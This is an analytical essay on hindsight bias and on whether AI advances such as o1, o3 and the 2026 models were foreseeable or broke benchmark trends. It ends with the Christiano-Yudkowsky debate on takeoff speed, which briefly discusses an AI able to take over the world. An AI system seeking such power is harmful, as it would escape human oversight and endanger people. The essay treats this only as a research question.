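Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and neither did a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the original has low replicability. The two failures are a reason to doubt that a short story about a forgotten war will produce the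 bias in every group of readers, but little reason to doubt the bias itself, which researchers have found with many other methods, including mock trials in which the effect was large.

### Three parts that can come apart

Roese and Vohs separate hindsight bias into three parts. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), come to see the outcome as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe that they personally could have predicted it ("I knew it would happen"). Psychologists call the last part foreseeability, which is confusing here because they mean a person's feeling about their own ability, not a judgment about dated evidence.

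Distorted memory, the feeling of foreseeability and the sense of inevitability don't always rise and fall together. *How many hindsight biases are there* reports three studies of political elections in which distorted memory and the feeling of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes went in opposite directions. A fourth study found a similar separation between distorted memory and the sense that the result was necessary. In an experiment with 210 people, *Controllability and hindsight components* (2010) found that bad outcomes could make people feel less able to have foreseen an event but see it as more inevitable. Roese and Vohs accept the separation but call the evidence for it sparse, and they think that a strong feeling of "I knew it" tends to bring with it a feeling that "it had to happen".

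This matters for the argument about o1 because a dated forecast corrects only the first part, memory. Someone who looks up their old prediction and finds that they gave the advance a 5% chance may still feel that it was bound to happen.

Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome increases hindsight bias only if people find a coherent story that resolves the surprise. The story of o1 is unusually neat because researchers had step-by-step prompting and reinforcement learning, and combined them. We should therefore expect more hindsight bias about o1 than about an ability that nobody can explain.

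### Two mock trials

The law requires jurors to judge a precaution by what people could have known before the accident. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can do this by giving 76 Stanford undergraduates an invented case about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the bridge in winter, when ice and debris might collect under it and cause a flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

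One group of students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. Other students heard the same witnesses in a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 57% found the city liable for not hiring an operator.

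The study was small, the jurors didn't deliberate together, and people may be readier to assign blame in a trial than in a committee meeting. The probabilities also clustered on either side of 10%, so some students may have decided who should pay and then picked a number to match. That would be just as unfair, but it would involve a different mental process.

Patent law has a similar problem, since an invention must not have been obvious before the inventor made it. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, ran the first experiments on this, giving mock jurors simplified versions of real patent disputes. Everyone read about the inventor's problem and the earlier technology, and some also read a sentence that revealed the solution. *A Nonobvious Comparison*, also by Mandel, combines the results of two studies of a product for teaching baseball. Of those who didn't read the extra sentence,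 34% thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with 71% of those who did. For a new kind of fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%.

These gaps of 37 and 31 points are about as large as the gap in the flood case, or a little larger. The patent task is also closer to the argument about o1, because you have to search through everything that might work before you know the answer, but afterwards you only have to check that one combination makes sense.

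### What reduces the bias

Trying harder doesn't reduce hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier experiments in which researchers urged people to make an effort, rewarded unbiased answers or explained the bias to them, all without success. In one version of their own trial, the judge also warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways things could have gone differently. Of the jurors who heard this, 56.0% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who didn't. Mandel's jurors weren't helped by a warning either, or by the legal tests that American courts had designed partly to counter the bias. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, calls an instruction given to jurors beforehand promising, but most of the evidence suggests that warnings don't work.

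Making people give reasons for outcomes that didn't happen does reduce hindsight bias. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, clinicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each of the other candidate diagnoses might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their instruction failed because it only asked jurors to imagine alternatives, whereas the successful studies made people state them.

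Listing two or three ways things could have gone differently is enough, and asking for ten can backfire. People who struggle to think of a tenth tend to take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely.

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. An early meta-analysis found that experts showed less bias, but Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and a stricter definition of an expert, found no relation between expertise and bias.

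The most thorough remedy is to hide the outcome from the person judging. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss Wexler and Schopp's 1989 proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn the outcome. This is hard to arrange because jurors can guess why they are in court, but it's much easier with a chart of benchmark scores, since anyone can cut off the last few points before giving it to an analyst.

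### How predictions improve with age

Hindsight bias makes a prediction look better partly through selection. After o1 came out, a reader who searched old forum posts for reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning would have found people who combined the two. That reader would not have found equally confident posts about ideas that failed, because nobody searches for those. Suppose the forums of 2022 contained 30 proposals that looked about equally good, and three of them worked out. A sensible reader at the time should have given each about a 10% chance, however convincing the right three look now. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who made the same point about Pearl Harbor, that it is much easier to tell which intelligence signals were relevant after the event.

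The other way is to read a vague remark as a precise one. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, aircraft drop what Wells called atomic bombs, and a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release the energy of atoms. Szilard did think of the chain reaction that year, but Wells's bombs release half of their energy over seventeen days, and his war comes in the 1950s. Wells deserves credit for seeing that radioactivity might make a terrible weapon. A reader in 1914 could not have learned from him how such a weapon would work, how strong it would be or when to expect it, although readers after 1945 easily fill in all three.

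Raising the estimated probability of an outcome after it happens is not always a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff makes a similar point about a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge can properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory.

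An example with AI shows how far this goes. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the field is ready for a breakthrough. If it is ready, the breakthrough has a 45% chance of arriving this year, and if not, 5%. The observer's forecast is then 25%. The breakthrough arrives, so the field was almost certainly ready:

1. The chance that it was ready is now 0.225 / 0.25, or 90%.
2. The revised estimate of how likely the breakthrough had been is 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 5%, or 41%.

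The observer has learned something real about the state of the field, but that knowledge was not available beforehand. A competent forecaster with the earlier evidence would still have said 25%, and whether the advance was foreseeable depends on that estimate.

### Choosing the curve afterwards

Changing the measure, curve and baseline reduced the Great Eastern's lead over its trend from 416 years to 11. Someone who already knows the result can keep adjusting those choices, in good faith, until the jump disappears.

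Suppose a measure stands at 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four consecutive years and then reaches 100 in the fifth. A straight line through the first four points reaches 100 only in year 10, so the result is five years early. An analyst who knows about the 100 may feel that the series was exponential all along. An exponential fitted to the first four points predicts 69 for the fifth year, which makes the result 0.8 years early. If the analyst also includes the new point in the fit, the curve gives 86 for that year, and the result is only 0.3 years early. Each step is defensible on its own, and an exponential might be the better curve. But the last fit includes the fifth-year result, so the analyst could not have made it beforehand.

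Choosing among even a few analyses can bias the result. If each of six reasonable analyses had an independent 20% chance of making a real jump look ordinary, the chance that at least one would is 74%. Real analyses share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but somebody who looks at all six and reports one is still much more likely to get the result they want than somebody who picks one in advance. People who want a break in the trend can do the same by choosing which straight line to compare the data against.

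A curve found afterwards may still be the right one. We can test it by checking how well it predicts measurements not used to choose it. The hyperbola for the navy's ships did badly on this test.

### The precursor that somebody always finds

In his comments on Christiano's essay about takeoff, Yudkowsky (2021) applied the same suspicion to precursors, the earlier and weaker systems that contain much of what a later advance needs. He guaranteed that, however suddenly powerful AI arrives, there will be "some way to look over the development history, and nod wisely" and point to earlier systems. He wrote that some step is always continuous on some level. An hour before the first critical nuclear pile, there was a pile that was not quite critical. Little in the underlying techniques of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was new, yet it broke the trend in how well machines played.

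He is right that finding a precursor afterwards proves very little. It doesn't show that anybody could have picked it out at the time, or that progress was smooth on the measure people cared about. He was criticizing a further step in the gradualist argument, the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology will have about 95% of the effect.

But the remark also protects his own view from the evidence, because a gradualist can never win the argument if precursors don't count. To avoid this, we can ask whether people recognised the precursor, and said what it was a precursor of, before the later system appeared. AlphaGo does fairly well on this test. In December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo beat a professional, researchers including several at DeepMind published a network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time and beat a traditional Go program in 97% of games without searching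 ahead. A Go programmer who read that paper had good reason to expect a large improvement, whatever the trend in ratings. Christiano's claim can also be tested if he and his critics agree in advance on how capable the slightly worse system has to be, how long before the main event it has to appear, and how much effect it should have had.

### "Nobody could have known"

The opposite error is to conclude that an advance was unforeseeable because the consensus missed it. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth asked economists at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. The British Academy replied the following year that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. Saying "nobody could have known" ignores the difference between foreseeing a crisis and foreseeing those details.

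Roese and Vohs describe "I never could have seen it coming" as a way for people to absolve themselves of blame. People tend to say it about setbacks they had some control over, such as a failure at work. They are more likely to claim they foresaw events they only watched, such as elections. Workers who had lost their jobs in a layoff showed less hindsight bias about it than colleagues who had kept theirs. If this carries over to AI, company executives and officials who failed to prepare for a jump will overstate how unforeseeable it was, and commentators will overstate how obvious it was.

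How much a missed consensus shows about predictability depends on how many forecasters had worked through the evidence. If fifty competent forecasters studied the relevant papers and none gave the advance more than 2%, it probably wasn't foreseeable from those papers. If most of them had never read the papers, their surprise reflects what they hadn't read rather than whether the advance was foreseeable. Hypermind's second miss on MMLU was of this kind, because Steinhardt had already published simple reasoning that gave a much better forecast.

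### Asking a model that has read only the past

Large language models offer a newer way to get a judge who doesn't know the outcome. A model learns from text collected up to a date called its training cutoff. In principle, anybody can ask a model whose cutoff falls before an event how likely that event is, and calculate the surprisal. The model resembles the skilled person of patent law. Researchers can also ask it the same question in a hundred different wordings, and ask about many events that didn't happen, which is more questions than a human panel would tolerate.

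If GPT-4 is asked to repeat the August 2021 MATH forecasts, its training data may include the outcome, even though most of the text ends in September 2021. OpenAI said the data also included a small amount of more recent material, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, after months of further training with human feedback. Minerva's 50.3% score on MATH had been public since the end of June 2022. Even one article about Minerva in the later material could raise a 10% forecast to 90% and cut the surprisal from 3.3 bits to 0.15.

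This leakage is the main flaw of the method, and it has several routes:

- Web pages keep their original date when somebody edits them, so a page from 2020 can contain a sentence from 2023.
- If the model can search the internet, a date filter won't catch every such page.
- The person asking can leak the answer. A question about whether one particular company will reach one particular score on one particular exam by September 2024 already suggests that something happened.

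Researchers can partly measure leakage by asking a model about pairs of events from the same months, one that happened and one that seemed equally plausible but didn't happen. A model with no later information should do no better on these pairs than good forecasters did at the time. Some groups have instead trained models from scratch on only old text, which prevents leakage by the first route if the dates are right. But old text is scarcer, so these models tend to be weaker, and a scanned book may include a modern introduction with later information in it.

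Later information makes an event that happened look more likely. If a model exposed to such information still gives an advance a low probability, that is some evidence that the advance was hard to foresee, as long as the model forecasts well on other questions. A high probability is much weaker evidence that the advance was predictable until somebody has ruled out leakage.

### Fixing the terms in advance

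Most of these errors become harder to make if people choose the terms before they know the result. To judge whether an advance was foreseeable:

1. Name the observer, the date and the event, including its size. For example: a score above 40% on MATH by June 2022, for somebody who had read the published papers by August 2021.
2. Decide what counts as a substantial probability, say 10%.
3. Collect the evidence by a rule that doesn't mention the outcome, such as every forecast on one platform that year, and keep the wrong ones.
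4. Get probabilities from people who don't know what happened. If everybody knows, have each of them write down two or three ways in which it could have turned out differently before they give a number.
5. Publish the probability along with the verdict, so that readers with a different threshold can apply their own.

To judge whether an advance broke the trend:

1. Choose the measure, and say who cared about it before the advance and why.
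2. Choose the curve by hiding the latest few points of the earlier record and seeing which candidate predicts them best.
3. Fix the start of the baseline and the number of years that will count as a discontinuity.
4. Leave the new result out of the fit.
5. If the jump has already happened, give the earlier data to an analyst without the name of the measure or the dates, since anybody who knows the field will recognise an error rate of 25.8% in 2011.
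6. Let people propose better curves afterwards, but judge those curves on the next measurement.

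## Reasoning models and the jumps of 2026 under both questions

Before OpenAI released o1, nobody had settled how to judge whether it was predictable or whether it broke the trend, so every judgment since carries some risk of hindsight bias. The best remaining safeguard is to try several baselines and report all the results.

### What o1 and o3 added

To train a reasoning model, developers give a language model many problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises. The model writes out a chain of thought for each problem, the program checks the final answer, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce chains like those that led to correct answers. These steps are repeated many times. The method only works if the model already gets some answers right, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to notice its mistakes,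 split hard steps into easier ones and give up on an approach that wasn't working.

The other addition was a way to get better answers by using more computation. On the AIME exam, o1 scored 74% with a single attempt at each problem, 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer, and 93% when a separate scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, and 362 points, above the threshold for a gold medal, with 10,000 submissions per problem.

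o1 improved on GPT-4o by a lot on some tests and a little on others, so whether it looks like a leap or a modest upgrade depends on the test. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o scored in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On GPQA, a set of science questions written for people with doctorates, accuracy rose from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology. On MMLU, it rose from 88% to 91%. People who compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview did not prefer o1-preview on some language tasks.

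OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, three months after o1-preview. It probably used the same approach with more reinforcement learning and much more computation per answer.

### How far ahead o1-preview was

A combined index doesn't rely on a single test, but its makers still have to choose what to include. Epoch AI says it built its Capabilities Index partly because individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, so o1-preview, which once scored 134, scores 135.8 in the 2026 table.

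On that table, the years-ahead calculation goes like this:

1. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. That is 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year.
2. o1-preview scored 135.8 on 12 September 2024, which was 5.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 3.0 points a year, this takes 1.9 years.
3. Only 0.23 years had passed, so o1-preview was about 1.7 years early.

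A table from late 2025 has slightly different scores, which give a baseline of 3.3 points a year and a lead of 1.4 years. A year and a half is a fair summary of the two estimates of the lead.

But this baseline starts from an unusually strong model. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, and according to Epoch AI no model since has led for even a third as long. Starting the trend line at such a high point makes it too flat, so later models look early. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from Epoch AI of 120.8 to 130.1. At the bottom of that range, progress before o1 would have been 7.2 points a year and o1-preview would have been about seven months early. At the top, there would have been no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the calculation would give an infinite lead.

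Other baselines give shorter leads:

| Baseline | Points a year | o1-preview's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| Record-setting models without reasoning training, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 9 months |
| Best models before April 2024 | 8 | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 3 months |
| Best models after April 2024 | 15 | 2 months |

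The comparison in the last row is circular. The rate of 15 points a year comes from a line fitted to models released up to the end of 2025, including o1-preview and its successors. If o1 started a faster trend, comparing it with that trend removes most of the effect we are trying to measure.

The row with 6 points a year includes several models that came out after o1, so nobody could have drawn that line in September 2024. The row with 8 points a year uses scores that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The 11.4 figure comes from four models released within four months. The two-point baseline at the top and the 8-a-year baseline are the most defensible, and they put the lead between six months and about a year and a half.

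All of these are far below ten years, the minimum for what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. On the flattest baseline, o1-preview would have needed about 161 points for a ten-year lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to reach that score, in April 2026.

### A small jump and a steeper slope

The more important change was in the rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 points, nearly nine years ahead of the trend line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No single release in that period raised the record by more than seven points.

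The dates do not quite fit the claim that o1 caused the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the rate of progress on its index rose by about 90% in April 2024, five months before o1. It dates a similar change in METR's time horizons to October 2024, when the rate rose by 40%, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

The April date may reflect a real pickup in progress before reasoning models. After a year in which nobody had clearly beaten GPT-4, the record changed hands four times between the end of February and late June 2024. The date may also be partly an artefact of fitting an unbroken line with one bend to data that contain a jump. Such a line can't rise vertically, so it fits best if it bends somewhat before the jump. The scores are too uncertain to separate these explanations, and Epoch AI says only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning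 models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. The researchers hid the later data, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then revealed one more result and repeated the process. This makes it much harder to choose a curve just because it fits results already known.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of maths tests. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast, so o1 seems to have been both a jump and a change of slope. However, several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and the researchers could not determine a precise rate.

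A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools, which is not what companies have been training them for. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures mostly cover programming and maths, where reinforcement learning is easiest because a computer can check the answers. Progress in work without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

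We can also estimate the size of the jump by how long models without the new training took to catch up, much as Sempere checked when a ship longer than the Great Eastern appeared. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched o1-preview's 135.8 points in February 2025, less than five months after o1-preview's release. By then, reasoning models had reached 142.7. The delay probably understates the jump, because developers can use the output of reasoning models to train ordinary ones.

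### One benchmark, 65 years or three

ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, shows a much larger departure from trend than the index. OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% to 5%, or 1.25 points a year. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3, which scored 75.7% at one compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Compared with a straight-line trend at the earlier rate, the lower score came 56 years early and the higher one 65 years early. Both gaps are well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

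But a straight line is a poor fit for a score that can't go below 0% or above 100%. The odds of solving a puzzle (the share solved divided by the share not solved) are more suitable because they have no upper limit. GPT-4's 2% in 2023 is odds of 1 to 49, and GPT-4o's 5% in 2024 is odds of 1 to 19. At that rate of growth, the odds would have reached 7 to 1, the level of the higher o3 score, about six years after GPT-4o. The o3 preview arrived seven months after GPT-4o, a little over five years ahead of that trend.

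Even that figure is sensitive to small changes in GPT-4's score. If GPT-4 had solved one puzzle in a hundred instead of two, the lead would be about three years, and if it had solved three, about ten years.

The record also covers only language models. ARC Prize notes that simple programs that try many possible rules could solve up to half of the puzzles years earlier, and that the contest's low-cost entries, combined, reached 81% on another set of hidden puzzles. The 2024 jump was therefore much smaller for computer programs in general than for language models.

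There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not test a version without that training. ARC Prize later estimated that the higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle. A person would do one for about $5. The higher score took 172 times as much computation as the lower one and was only 12 points better. OpenAI eventually sold a different version of o3.

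The version of o3 released in April 2025 scored 147.1 on Epoch AI's index, 4.4 points above o1 four months earlier. That is a rate of 13 points a year, almost exactly the usual rate for reasoning models. So o3 broke sharply from the narrow trend on the puzzles but stayed on the broader trend. The difference is less surprising given that the puzzles were designed to test something earlier language models were bad at.

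### Who saw it coming

Three of the better forecasts of o1 each meet some of the standards for a prediction that counts, such as giving a date, a size, a probability and the right reasons.

In 2021 Andy Jones published experiments with programs that play the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This was a good reason to think that other AI systems could make up for less training computation by using more when they run. But Jones studied only a board game, and he gave no date or probability for language models.

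According to ARC Prize, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hinted in a June 2023 interview that his company was working on a search through possible chains of thought. He had the right general idea, but he didn't say how large the gain would be, when it would come or how likely it was. ARC Prize was also guessing when it described o3 as using this kind of search.

The closest of the three came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring and may have known things that outsiders didn't. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their errors, and so to use far more computation per answer. He thought the gain might be comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His reasons were right, but he gave no probability for this particular advance and no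 date more exact than the next few years.

All three are remembered because they turned out well, so we can't use them to estimate how often such ideas fail. Still, someone who had read them by the summer of 2024 could reasonably have put the chance of a large gain in maths within a year at well over 10%. That makes o1 foreseeable as a kind of advance, but it doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen a score of 74% on the AIME in September.

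François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, had largely anticipated o3's method but was surprised by how high it scored. He called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities. In the same article, he recalled that he had earlier named a search for programs, guided by a neural network, as the best path to AGI. He thought o3 was doing something close to this, although its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which could not be run and checked directly.

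Other companies followed quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index. The short gap suggests that the method was within reach of several companies by late 2024. This is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, which is often the hardest thing to find out in machine learning.

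### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model at the release, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

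It is hard to say whether this broke a trend, because there was no trend to break. ARC-AGI-3 was new in March, and AI Impacts leaves out first steps from zero for good reason. All we can do is compare the second step with the first:

- In points, the score rose by about 30 in the four months to July and by 32.5 in the six weeks after that. On a straight line through the first two results, GPT-6 Astra was about three months early.
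- In odds, the score went from 1 to 199 in March to 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. The odds roughly tripled every month until July and then grew slightly more slowly, so GPT-6 Astra was on trend.

The result also depended on the software around the model, which ARC Prize calls a harness. The harness passes the state of the game to the model, sends the model's moves back and controls how much of the past the model can still see. The 62.7% is from the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies fairly. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. Comparing March's 0.5% with the 99.9% would mix an improvement in models with a change in the harness.

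Epoch AI's index showed nothing unusual in July. Claude Opus 5 scored 159 points, slightly below Claude Fable 5's record of 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Epoch AI has since raised both scores by a point or two without changing their order. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the usual rate.

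A formula that Epoch AI uses for some of its indexes helps to explain how a benchmark can leap while general ability climbs steadily. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose ability rises by 15 points a year, and every question on a new benchmark has b = 160 and a = 0.5. A model with an ability of 150 gets 0.7% of them right. Six months later the best model, at 157.5, gets 22%, and six months after that, at 165, it gets 92%. Ability rose at a constant rate all year, but to anyone watching only this benchmark, it would have seemed to jump suddenly from almost nothing.

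People who build new benchmarks make such leaps more likely because they choose questions that current systems fail. Scores start low, and the next few generations of models cross the difficult range all at once. FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, followed a similar path in 2026. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in the year and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI revised the problems in between, which may account for a little of the difference.

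This probably doesn't fully explain the gain on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored no higher than Claude Fable 5 on the index, and going from 0.5% to 30% in four months is faster than the rise in the example. Some of the gain must have come from skills the index hardly measures, or from training on similar games.

The best evidence available in March for predicting this score was the history of other benchmarks. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and scores on the first ARC-AGI rose from 5% to 87.5% in seven months once a new kind of model appeared. A careful forecaster should have expected this score to rise steeply at some point, and could have given it at least a one in ten chance of reaching 30% by the end of the year. It reached 62.7% in less than six months, faster than that history suggested. Properly judging how predictable this was would require forecasts made in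 the spring and selected without regard to the outcome.

### The autumn of 2026

The most recent evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Globaia, which charts AI progress using Epoch AI's data, gives it 174 points, seven more than GPT-6 Astra scored two months earlier. At 15 points a year, a seven-point gain takes about five and a half months, so the new model was three or four months early. Its gain in points was larger than o1-preview's, but its lead was smaller than the one o1-preview had over the slow progress of 2023. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra also come from different versions of the index, so part of the gain may not be real.

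Scores on individual tests again rose by very different amounts. On RoboDojo, a simulation in which a model controls a two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. On a set of demanding programming tasks, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 came second to a Google model on a test of office work.

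In the same month, METR published an assessment of the pace of progress inside Anthropic, based on internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores that included unreleased models. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch index before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

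This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that the public record rose steadily by 14 points a year until the summer of 2026. Both can be true if Anthropic was behind the leaders in 2025 and then caught up. When METR added other companies' models, the increase fell to 1.4 times. METR thinks this lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic had been behind, but too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

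If the pace really has doubled, it surprised even people who expected fast progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had published forecasts in August 2026. Its most bullish forecaster had given a pace this high a probability below 4%, a surprisal of more than 4.6 bits. These forecasters follow the evidence closely and had no obvious reason to underestimate. But the doubling is itself an estimate, and if the pace is 1.4 times the earlier one, their error was much smaller.

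It is also unclear whether the autumn brought another jump or another change of slope. A single, unusually large training run would explain a jump, while AI systems that speed up research, as METR suspects, would explain a steeper slope. Commentators at the publication Scheme pointed out that the data available in November fit both explanations equally well.

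## What continuity implies about takeoff

Whether the models of autumn 2026 jumped or merely climbed faster would matter less if smooth progress guaranteed a gentle takeoff. Christiano argued in 2018 that it very nearly does. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, disagreeing with most of it, and the two then argued about it online that evening. Christiano's argument goes roughly like this:

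1. Before anybody builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one.
2. The slightly weaker one will have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. The gap between them will probably be years, because companies will want the profits from the weaker one as soon as they can get them.
4. So when the extremely powerful AI arrives, AI will already be transforming the world.

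Christiano's test of this conclusion is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output that doubles every 25 years grows by about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the world would fail the test.

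Yudkowsky did not expect a four-year doubling of output before the first one-year doubling. He thought the most likely future was one where "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The first one-year doubling would then come from whatever the AI builds out of the solar system, if we count that as output.

World output has never come close to growing 19% a year, so the test hasn't settled the argument. We can still ask how much of each step follows from smooth progress.

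### A weaker version comes first

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker AI will come before a powerful one, but he objects that it may come only an hour before, as the almost-critical nuclear pile in Chicago preceded the critical one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none of them was an aeroplane that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. Continuity in the technology implies that weaker versions come first, but not how much earlier they come.

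Christiano bases his timescale of years on an economic argument. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, for six months of enormous profits. The argument only works if several investors know roughly which kind of AI will be profitable.

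They disagreed about AlphaGo for this reason. Yudkowsky saw it as a clear break in the trend. Christiano replied that individual programmers had been setting the records in computer Go until a large laboratory took over, and that the jump was "still more like a few years". He guessed that progress in Go would look normal plotted against research spending, though he admitted he didn't know the details. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time anyone builds an extremely powerful system, leaving few cheap improvements for a newcomer to find. But he said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the industry's spending jumped from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

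Yudkowsky answered that money can go to the wrong projects. When the Wright brothers flew, most spending on transport went to other things, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. Other companies were investing billions in software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team with as many people and as much computing power was building a similar system. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovation depends on "secrets", things that people could know but few do. Christiano's argument assumes that the path to AGI contains no valuable secrets.

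So continuity depends partly on whether companies can foresee the path to powerful AI. If many can, they'll all invest in it, and each will improve a little on the others. If only one can, it may take several steps before anybody else starts, and the rest of the world will see a jump. o1 fits Christiano's view better, since DeepSeek caught up within months and o1-preview was not far ahead of the trend. But o1 was a single short-lived secret, which is weak evidence that there are no bigger ones.

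### Nearly as good, nearly as powerful

Yudkowsky thinks the second step is invalid. He asks which company had 95% of Amazon's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth 10% as much, and which cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These are not very good examples because both markets tend to reward one winner. A company can end up with most of the money even if its product was only slightly better than what customers had before.

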